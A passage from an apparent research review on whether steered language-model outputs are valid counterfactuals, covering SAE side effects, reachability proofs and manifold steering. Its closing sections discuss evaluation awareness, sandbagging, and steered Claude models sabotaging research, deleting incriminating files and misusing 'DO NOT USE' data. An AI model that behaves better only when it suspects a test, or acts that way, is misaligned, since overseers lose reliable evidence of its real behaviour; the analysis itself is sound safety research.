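To test this, Mueller and colleagues found the feature with the largest estimated effect on each attribute value, clamped it to five times its highest reading, and kept the SAE's reconstruction error. Probes on the model's last layer measured how far every attribute moved. They summarised each row of the resulting table as

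selectivity = (change in the intended value) / (sum of the changes in the values of other attributes)

with all changes counted as positive. A score of 1 means that the intended change was as large as all the unintended ones together, and a feature with no side effects would have an infinite score. These are the average scores:

| Type of SAE | Correlation in its training data | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
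|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Fixed number of active features | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Fixed number of active features | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The denominator adds up seven to nine values, so a score of 0.30 means that the unrelated values each moved, on average, roughly 40% as much as the intended one. A few features scored much better, above 1. The column scores, which compare an attribute's own feature with the other features that change it, averaged between 0.21 and 0.42.

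Raising the correlation between attributes in the SAE's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 did not generally make steering less selective, so these correlations are not the main cause of the side effects. But the language models had also learned from ordinary text, which the study did not vary. Scientific writing uses the passive more often than most writing does, so an edit towards science might make passives more likely because of what the model learned before the SAE was trained.

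Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). They conclude that the features act on separate parts of the activation space but can still affect the same attributes. Additivity is weak evidence for separate parts, because the effects of two edits along the same direction also add up if the model responds in proportion to the size of the edit. The result is more useful in practice, because someone who has measured the side effects of single edits can predict those of a pair.

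The study measured log-odds from probes and did not check generated text. The probes were at chance on unrelated attributes in ordinary sentences, as they should be. But clamping at five times the maximum produces unusual activations on which the probes may be wrong, so some of the measured side effects could be probe errors.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Since features differ so much, it would help to identify the clean ones in advance. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried this with 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of a passage and measured two quantities:

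- Stability is how consistently the edit pushes the next-token logits in the same direction across passages, as an average absolute cosine similarity.
- Collateral is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the logits.

A regression then predicted these from statistics that require no steering, such as how crowded the directions around a feature are, which other features tend to be active with it, and how widely its direction affects the logits. For the number of later features that changed, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over eight measures of stability and side effects, the predictions were 0.19 to 0.45 better than those based only on how often a feature is active.

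Duan then used the regression to rank features left out of the fit, and steered on new passages with the ones that had the best and worst predictions. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
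| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Choosing features this way reduced collateral by about a quarter in Llama, 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma. The reduction in Pythia could be due to chance. Stability improved reliably only in GPT-2 and Pythia. The best single predictor of collateral also varied by model. In GPT-2 it was crowding, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This fits the suspicion, raised by the experiments of Khan and colleagues, that features in crowded regions need less strength because steering one also steers its neighbours. In Llama it was the size of a feature's direct effect on the logits. An experimenter would therefore need to refit the regression for each model and SAE.

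Collateral in this sense is only a rough guide to unwanted change. A feature for winter that correctly activates later features for snow and coats gets a worse score than one that activates nothing. The count also doesn't show which attributes of the text will change. Screening can help the experimenter choose which features to test, but they still have to fill in the table for each one.

### When the whole text gets worse

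Coherence needs its own column because the other columns mean little when a reply is incoherent. For example, nobody can tell whether a garbled reply kept its original tone.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that steered replies were much less coherent and relevant than replies from models told in the prompt how to behave. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from personality traits and punctuation habits to imitations of Marie Curie, and tested each on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

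Steering still often produced the intended behaviour. For personality traits, it scored 90.8 on the trait itself, slightly above the prompted Llama's 87.9. For public figures, it scored 51.4, well below the prompted Llama's 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

Much of the damage depends on steering strength. As strength increased, trait scores usually rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance kept falling, approaching zero at the highest strengths. The averages of 49.3 and 44.0 cover all trials, so they may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer. For both reasons, the averages are a poor estimate of the damage done by careful steering.

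More recent steering methods still lag behind prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared each method's effect on the target with a combined score for damage to language quality, task performance, safety and reliability. On both models tested, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more damage. This result depends on how the benchmark weights each kind of damage.

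### Correcting for leaked changes afterwards

Researchers who want only an average effect may be able to correct for off-target changes statistically. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) want to use steered texts in experiments on readers, for example to test whether insults make people less likely to agree with a comment. They call these texts "quasi-counterfactuals" because steering tends to change other properties too.

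If the insulting comments are also shorter, a plain comparison mixes the effect of insults with that of length. Researchers usually address this by comparing comments that are otherwise alike. To find them, they can match comments by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to summarise each text. But a good embedding also captures the insults, so no polite comment matches an insulting one. A cruder embedding might leave out the insults, but it would also miss other differences that matter.

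Feldman and colleagues remove the insults from the embedding by residualization, which means subtracting whatever the treatment predicts:

1. Steer at a range of strengths and measure how strongly the feature is present in each text. Label the top fifth "high" and the bottom fifth "low".
2. Compute an embedding for every text in these two groups.
3. Predict each number in the embedding from the label alone, and keep only the difference between the actual and the predicted number.
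4. Estimate the effect of the label on readers, using these differences as controls.

With only two labels, the prediction in step 3 is roughly each group's average. Suppose one of the numbers averages 0.8 in the high group and 0.2 in the low group. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.1 for both a high text with 0.9 and a low text with 0.3, so the analysis can treat them as comparable. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, which carried much of the information about the label.

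They tested the method on 607,500 texts, which three models generated in response to council meeting comments, political advertisements and Reddit posts. They removed texts that a judge found incoherent. No people read the rest. Instead, formulas generated the readers' reactions, with a true average effect of 5. These are the average errors in the estimated effect:

| Model | Full embedding | After residualization | First component dropped |
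|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Estimates using the full embedding were off by about four fifths of the true effect, and residualization removed more than half of that error. The table covers only features that steered reasonably well. For weaker features in Qwen, the average error was 379 after residualization, because some runs failed completely, and 0.8 after dropping the first component.

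The method makes texts from the two groups comparable again, but it cannot correct for a side effect that occurs in every steered text. Suppose insults lower agreement by 2 points, brevity lowers it by 1, and steering always shortens the comment. The groups then differ by 3 points. Step 3 subtracts each group's average from the embedding, which removes the difference in length along with the difference in insults. The controls therefore cannot adjust for length, and the estimate stays at 3 points when the effect of insults is only 2.

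The simulation could not have revealed this problem. Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated reactions from the residualized embeddings, so a difference that step 3 removes had no influence on the simulated readers. They prove that the error stays small if the remaining differences between the groups are small or hardly affect readers, but their method doesn't measure whether either condition holds, which an attribute table could do. If the table showed that the insulting comments were shorter, the researchers could generate insulting comments of normal length and short polite ones, and estimate the effects of insults and length separately.

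Residualization changes only the numbers used as controls and leaves the texts unchanged. A comment that became shorter as well as ruder is still the wrong counterfactual for the original comment, even when the estimated average effect of rudeness is right.

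## Whether a steered state is one the model could reach by itself

An edit can pass all three tests and still give the model an activation that no prompt would produce. The steered text would then show how the model behaves in a state it never enters on its own. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (April 2026) that almost all steered activations are ones no prompt can produce.

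### Why no prompt gives exactly the same activation

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of possible prompts is countable, meaning its members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one activation at a chosen layer and token, so the activations that prompts can produce are countable too. Activation space is continuous, and a countable set of points takes up no volume in it. If a random vector is added to an activation, the probability that the result exactly matches an activation some prompt can produce is therefore zero.

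Real steering vectors are not random, because they come from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore give a second argument, in which the chance lies in the model's weights. It has four premises:

- Training began from random weights with a continuous distribution and took a finite number of steps.
- The functions inside the model are analytic, which means that a power series describes them near every point. This holds for common choices such as GELU.
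- The arithmetic is exact, with no rounding.
- Each of the two sets of examples behind the steering vector contains at least two prompts, and the prompts vary in length and wording.

When a model is steered on one prompt, the squared distance between the steered activation and any other prompt's natural activation is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so one set of weights that gives a positive distance rules out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for every kind of pair of prompts. Because there are only countably many pairs, the set of weights that give a zero distance for at least one pair also has probability zero.

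A model with a single weight θ shows how this works. Suppose four prompts have the activations θ, θ², θ³ and θ⁴, and the steering vector is the average of the second and third minus the average of the first and fourth. Steering the first prompt gives an activation that differs from the second prompt's by

θ(1 − θ)(1 + θ²)/2

This is zero only if θ is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution is almost surely neither. With only one prompt in each set, the vector could be θ² − θ. Steering the first prompt would then give exactly the second prompt's activation for every θ, so the theorem requires at least two prompts.

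A further theorem covers vectors designed to match another prompt's activation. Such a vector can produce a match at one token, but if the experimenter adds it at the next token too, the steered activation there almost surely differs from the other prompt's.

The constructions assume that the model adds a position vector to each token's vector. The three models in the experiments instead encode position inside the attention mechanism, so the proof would need some changes to strictly cover them.

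### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They used one vector to suppress refusal and another to give the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each.

Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. On unsteered activations, the distance for the correct token was close to zero, and the algorithm recovered the original prompts in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token every time because even the closest token's activation was far away. The search covers every activation the unsteered model can produce at the first position, since no earlier tokens can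 affect it. But a steered activation could still match one at a later position in some other prompt.

Keeping the closest token at each position anyway usually gave back the original prompt, which produced ordinary unsteered replies. This remained true in Llama at high steering strengths. Steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them closer to any other prompt in the search.

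They also placed up to 64 examples of steered replies before the prompt. In Llama, adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, even though the model behaved more like the steered model after 32 or 64 examples. The distance didn't fall in the other two models either. Llama also copied a steered reply word for word when told to, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different activations, so a prompt may still produce the steered behaviour even if it doesn't reproduce the steered activations.

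### Why an exact match is the wrong standard

The theorem concerns only exact matches and sets no minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest one a prompt can produce. Ratios of whole numbers between 0 and 1 are countable, as prompts are. π/10 is not one of these ratios, but 0.314 is within 0.0002 of it and others come arbitrarily close. The theorem also applies to a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would have no visible effect on the text. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation.

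A model may fail to match itself under this standard, because processing several prompts together changes the activations slightly. In most runs, Mishra and colleagues therefore counted a match when one token was about ten times closer than the next closest. Real models also round their numbers, so only finitely many activations are possible, which removes the basis for the claim about probability zero. A heavily rounded Llama gave similar experimental results, but the proof does not cover it.

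An unsteered model could produce any steered text, however rarely, because it gives every token a probability above zero. The exception is when the sampler excludes unlikely tokens. Since nearly every text is exactly reachable and nearly every edited activation is not, exact reachability can't separate good edits from bad ones. It is more informative to measure how far the edit moves the activation and what the later layers do with it.

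Two other papers compare steering with prompting more directly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an added instruction as an activation edit, measures the change it causes at each token, and looks for simpler functions that imitate this change. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition under which adding a vector changes an attention layer's output in the same way a prompt would. The condition depends on the current activation, so a vector that satisfies it at one token may not satisfy it at the next.

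### An unnatural state that the model uses correctly

In the state-tracking experiment from the section on counterfactual functions, Shih and colleagues changed a hidden bit inside the model and left the written bit alone. Ordinary text is unlikely to produce this combination, yet the model computed the next bit from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other.

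To make the edit, they averaged the activations for each value of the bit and added the difference between the averages, restricted to 16 of 3,584 directions. The size of the edit therefore came from differences between the model's own activations. One direction was enough in the first version of the task, and two were enough in the second.

They also checked whether the edit carried over an answer along with the bit. They took the activation from a real case with the opposite bit, chosen so that its next bit was the wrong answer for the current move. The model applied the current move to the new bit 80% of the time in the first version and 90% in the second. Otherwise, it gave the next bit from the other case.

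Only models trained to write down every intermediate state used the edited bit in this way. In the untrained model and one trained only on final answers, a classifier could read the current bit perfectly from the activations, but editing that bit left their next bit at chance level. The main result held in a second model, Mistral 7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

The effect also lasted when the trained Qwen model wrote the intermediate states itself. The final answer followed the edited bit in 72% of cases in the first version and 85% in the second. These figures cover only runs with no mistakes before the edit, which were 46% of all runs in the first version and 77% in the second.

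### Vectors far larger than the natural change

Shih and colleagues then tested whether ordinary steering also works by giving the model an activation it would naturally use. They chose two cases where steering was known to work well: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen 2.5 7B, and translating from English to Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B.

Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so that *dog* might be paired with the Spanish for *cat*. They built the steering vector from the average outputs of a few attention components on prompts with correct examples. They then added it to the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the right answer.

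A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means the improvement produced by replacing the last token's activation in every remaining layer with the corresponding activation from the correct prompt.

| Edit to the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
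| Steering vector, reduced to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the same size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between a model's activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of the natural change, they had almost no effect. Steering therefore did not work by restoring the activation that correct examples would have produced at that point.

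However, the second row shows that even the model's own activation from the correct prompt had no effect when the researchers inserted it at one layer, probably because the earlier tokens still carried information from the shuffled examples. An edit of natural size may therefore not work at that position, whatever its direction. The ratios of 77 and 26 also depend on which prompts are compared, since activations could be much further apart for two prompts about different subjects than for two versions of the same prompt.

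The last three rows show the equal-size comparison from the previous section, where the effect was specific to the intended vector in Llama but not in Qwen. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the models.

In the reversibility test, the vector was added at its usual layer and subtracted at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction was delayed until layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The models therefore seemed to rely on the added vector deep into the network instead of entering a state that would last without it, although some of the loss may come from subtracting too much.

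Another test assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. But part of the steering effect stayed with the same printed label after the swap, so the vector did not simply stand for "the correct answer".

### Distance can mislead

An activation can fall outside the region of natural activations even if each of its values is common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Clamping a feature to a value from another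 text can move an activation outside the natural region in the same way.

They found such departures with difference-of-averages vectors, SAE reconstructions and a method that learns which part of an activation to swap. They call a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate. A pernicious departure is hard to notice because the model may still produce the expected answer.

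*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance can be used to tell the two apart. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an edit pushed later activations outside their natural range. Switching the pathways off let them see exactly which successful edits had depended on the pathways.

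Two common distance measures, applied where the edit was made, could not identify the edits that worked through a planted pathway. Their ROC AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", where 0.5 is chance, and never exceeded 0.62 on a grammar task. Scores below 0.5 mean that these edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful edits.

A check on later layers did better. It restricts each unit in those layers to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Its ROC AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units left their natural range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

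Planted pathways cannot show how often such pathways occur in real models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on later units being outside their normal ranges. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure reached about 30% on the grammar task for one kind of edit, which Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the directions that normally carry the answer. The check would also have missed pathways that stay within the normal ranges. A short distance therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit works as the model normally does, and the long distances that Shih and colleagues measured do not prove that their vectors worked in some other way.

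### Different vectors with the same effect

Even the output may not show which internal change produced it. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two numbers in the activation, adding (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) has the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this with an approximation for small edits:

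new logits ≈ old logits + αJv

The matrix J contains the response of each logit to a small change in each number of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v leaves its effect unchanged, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to v. But J changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The proof does not cover this.

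"Do steered language model outputs count as valid counterfactuals?" describes experiments that steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and measured the traits with classifiers. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Steering vectors from two methods gave scores less than 0.27 standard deviations apart, although the vectors' cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

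This is weaker evidence than it seems. The random vector had length one while the steering vector kept its natural length, so the change may have been relatively small. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector did much. This is a concern for the pair with a similarity of −0.54, because those two vectors point partly in opposite directions.

The added vector also changed the logits. When it was as long as the steering vector, it moved them 54% to 105% as far as steering had, whereas a vector with Jv₀ = 0 would hardly have moved them at all. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further still, which Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but the replacement is a bigger step because two vectors of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, adding the vector would move the logits about 0.71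 times as far as the replacement does. In Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73.

The experiments show that a classifier for one trait often cannot distinguish steering vectors that the model processes differently. For example, several vectors may make a reply equally formal, but some may leave the activation much closer to its natural range than others. This is a problem for anyone who wants to read the steered text as a counterfactual about one internal variable.

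### Following the natural surface

Steering can avoid unnatural activations by staying on a path that natural activations follow. Suppose a model stores the seasons on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). Steering in a straight line from winter to summer passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from all four seasons, while steering along the circle passes through spring at the halfway point.

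Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a loop of this kind for days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

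They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. They scored each path by how far its next-token probabilities strayed from those of the unsteered model, so lower is better:

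| Answers | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also searched for activations that would make the probabilities change in the natural way. The resulting paths were closer to the fitted curve than straight lines were, which supports the idea that the curve reflects how the model uses these concepts.

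The two methods start and end at the same activations and differ only in between, so the curve matters for partial edits and for choosing a steering strength, but much less for a counterfactual that changes Monday to Thursday. Moving an activation onto a curve through averaged activations also discards some of the details that set the prompt apart from others with the same answer, and a counterfactual should keep those details. The researchers could fit the curves because they already knew the order of the days and letters. They have not tested concepts such as refusal, or texts longer than one token.

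*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage when steering a model's predictions towards a chosen probability distribution. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model becomes less capable as steering moves its activations further from the natural surface. Finlayson and colleagues describe error-correcting regions, which suggest that later layers pull activations back. If so, small departures may matter less.

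### Does a counterfactual have to be reachable?

In Pearl's theory, interventions can create combinations that the normal causes never produce. In the garden from the first section, for example, a plot with soil of quality 3 never gets 5 litres of water unless someone intervenes, but there is still a definite answer to how much it would have yielded with 5 litres.

The prompt and the earlier layers normally determine an activation, and steering overrides them. So a steered output isn't an invalid counterfactual just because no prompt produces the steered activation. Similarly, we can ask what would happen if this plot got 5 litres, even though the gardener's rule never gives it that amount.

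The garden also shows where extreme interventions go wrong. At 385 litres, 77 times as much as 5, the harvest equation predicts 396 kilograms, but real plants would drown. A language model has no such gap between equation and reality, because its later layers are the equations. Running them on any activation gives the model's true output for that activation. But the experimenter's interpretation of the activation may be wrong. Later layers learned to use activations in the range that normally occurs, so one far outside it may no longer function as "past tense" in those layers, even if the model writes a verb in the past tense.

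Whether a steered output is a valid counterfactual therefore depends on the claim being made, and Grant and colleagues say the same of the harm done by unnatural activations. If an experimenter steers a model along a direction for harmful requests and the model refuses, the run shows what the model would have written with that activation, whether or not any prompt could produce the activation. To say that the model would have refused if it had judged the request harmful, the experimenter needs evidence that the edit affects later layers as such a judgement would. Shih and colleagues had this kind of evidence for the hidden bit, because the effect of their edit changed correctly with the next move.

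Reachability does matter for claims about what the model would have written if the user had worded the request differently, because the normal causes stay in place. Steering can at best approximate the answer, which running the model on the reworded request gives directly.

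## What failures mean for probing and for controlling a model

The same failed test can make steering useless for probing a model but hardly matter for controlling it. Researchers probe a model to learn why it behaves as it does, so an edit that changes more than they intended can lead them to a wrong conclusion. Someone who steers a model to get better replies may not care why the edit works.

| Claim or use | What it requires |
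|---|---|
| This direction affects the behaviour | A larger effect than other directions of the same length |
| The model is able to do this | Steered successes that guessing can't explain |
| The model would behave differently on average if it had not noticed something | Effectiveness on what the model notices, composition, few off-target effects |
| This particular reply would have been different | The same for a single case, with the sampling noise held fixed |
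| Steering improves a model that people use | Effectiveness and few off-target effects on the inputs it will receive; composition if steering is always on |

### From a handle to an explanation

Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that works a control handle. Steering with it successfully doesn't show that it plays any part in the model's ordinary behaviour, just as setting off a smoke alarm with the test button doesn't show that the button set it off last night.

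To claim that a direction caused one refusal, an experimenter has to know that the model would have replied differently without it. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable at present. They suggest evidence that would at least support treating the direction as a variable the model uses. The vector should work on new kinds of text, act through a limited part of the activation, and combine correctly with the model's other computations. After Shih and colleagues edited the hidden bit, the model applied the next move to it correctly, which came close to meeting the last condition.

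Some probing requires much less. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features related to evaluations, which partly uncovered sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). If a steered model solves problems it failed before, it has the ability, even if the vector is random. The main exception is a vector that merely favours the right answer label, like the one Yuan and Vlachos examined.

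### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

It is harder to find out what a model would do than what it can do. Before releasing a model, companies test it in invented situations where it could misbehave. If it recognises the test and behaves better as a result, the test makes it look safer than it will be in use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes an attempt to solve this problem by steering. In one set of 100 scenarios, the model never misbehaved, but it mentioned in more than 80% of its replies that the situation might be a test. Anthropic wanted to know how much this awareness influenced the model's behaviour.

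The researchers selected 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". During training, four of these had become more active on tests of misconduct. The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. For example, one was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario."

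They subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They chose the strengths by trial, looking for large effects without serious damage to the text, and excluded replies that a classifier marked as garbled.

| Scenarios | Replies mentioning a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, steered | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
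| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the 100 temptations, all 14 vectors significantly reduced how often replies mentioned a test. Most produced misconduct in 1% to 5% of cases or none. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of a test less and never produced misconduct.

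The control shows that not every edit of this size makes the model misbehave. It is a looser check on the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not match those vectors' lengths. A random feature is also probably inactive in these scenarios, so subtracting it may disturb the model less than suppressing an active feature would. A stricter control would suppress features that are active in the scenarios but unrelated to tests.

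*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on research into model internals, describes the highest result as a "more realistic 8% misalignment rate". This assumes that the steered replies are valid counterfactuals, meaning that they show what the model would have done had it not recognised the tests. Anthropic concludes only that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". The 8% is also a poor estimate of any real rate. It is the highest result from 14 vectors, at strengths chosen to produce large effects, and with 100 prompts its 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%.

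### When steering removes only the words

If steering fails to stop the model recognising a test, the model will keep behaving as it does in tests, and the steered rate of misconduct will be too low. Anthropic measured effectiveness by whether the replies mentioned a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The zero rate for financial crimes could therefore mean that the model behaves well even when it believes the situation is real, or that steering did not change what it believed.

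Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) compared internal and written signs of evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as ordinary use and once as a test. At the best layer, this direction distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with a ROC AUC above 0.7 in every model.

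They then sampled three replies to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting its behaviour to the test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The correlation between the internal reading and the written score stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was weaker than the highest correlation for random directions. With so few scores above 0, there was little variation to correlate, but the result is still a reason not to treat written awareness as a measure of internal awareness.

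Steering along the direction did change the text. When Heidari and colleagues steered towards "this is a test", the average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty replies. Heidari and colleagues interpret an average above 1 as some awareness on any prompt, but a score of 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would also average 1.5. The strongest edits were about as long as a typical activation, so they may have put the models in states far from any that ordinary prompts produce.

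More recent Claude models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi about that earlier model, reports that steering reduced written awareness but had less effect on unwritten awareness. If so, steered tests of Opus 4.6 may not have fully shown how it would behave if it did not know it was being tested.

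### When steering removes too much

Off-target changes could instead make the steered rate of misconduct too high. A feature for fake or suspicious content may help a model detect fraud as well as tests. Suppressing it could make the model easier to deceive, which would increase misconduct even in situations the model would not have classified as tests.

Anthropic also suppressed the vectors in 50 longer conversations, where another model played the user and set up the situation. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of misconduct more than suppressing random features did. In one conversation, the model wrote that training a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" would break the rules, then did it anyway. The steered model generally went along with harmful instructions but did not pursue harmful aims of its own, as one would expect if it had become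 less suspicious of its instructions.

The report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by thezvi, raises this possibility. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set it up. The model may therefore cooperate more in real use than in tests. But it may also recognise misuse partly by asking whether a situation is a test, in which case it would ask this in real use too. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, also reports more cooperation with misuse, but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

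An experimenter could compare the two explanations by measuring how active the direction is during real attempts at misuse, without steering. If it is active there, the model may be using it to recognise misuse, and suppressing it would remove a safeguard that normally protects users. The steered result would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves in real use, even if steering removed all awareness of being tested.

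Anthropic also considered whether the vectors mix awareness of tests with something like ethical behaviour. It thought this unlikely because the prompts used to build them do not mention good or bad conduct. But the vectors could still reflect other differences between the prompts. For example, one vector came from comparing a prompt that described a test with a prompt that had no description.

The edits may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that skipping this discussion is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. The edit may have made the model take every available action without much thought.

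### Composition and reversibility in the same experiment

Composition requires that suppressing awareness change nothing when the model does not think it is being tested. If misconduct rises in these cases too, the edit causes some of it directly, and the steered rate is again too high. These cases are hard to identify because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In the file-deletion scenario, the unsteered reply did not mention a test, and the model refused to delete the files. Anthropic takes the change under steering as suggestive evidence that unwritten awareness of a test had contributed to the refusal. But if the model had not recognised a test, steering should have left its reply unchanged, and the same pair of replies is a failed null edit.

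The financial scenarios are somewhat reassuring because they show that the vectors do not cause misconduct in every situation. Only 10% of the unsteered replies mentioned a test, and steering produced no misconduct. But these scenarios may be less tempting. Better null cases would tempt the model a little, while several independent measures showed no sign that it was aware of being tested.

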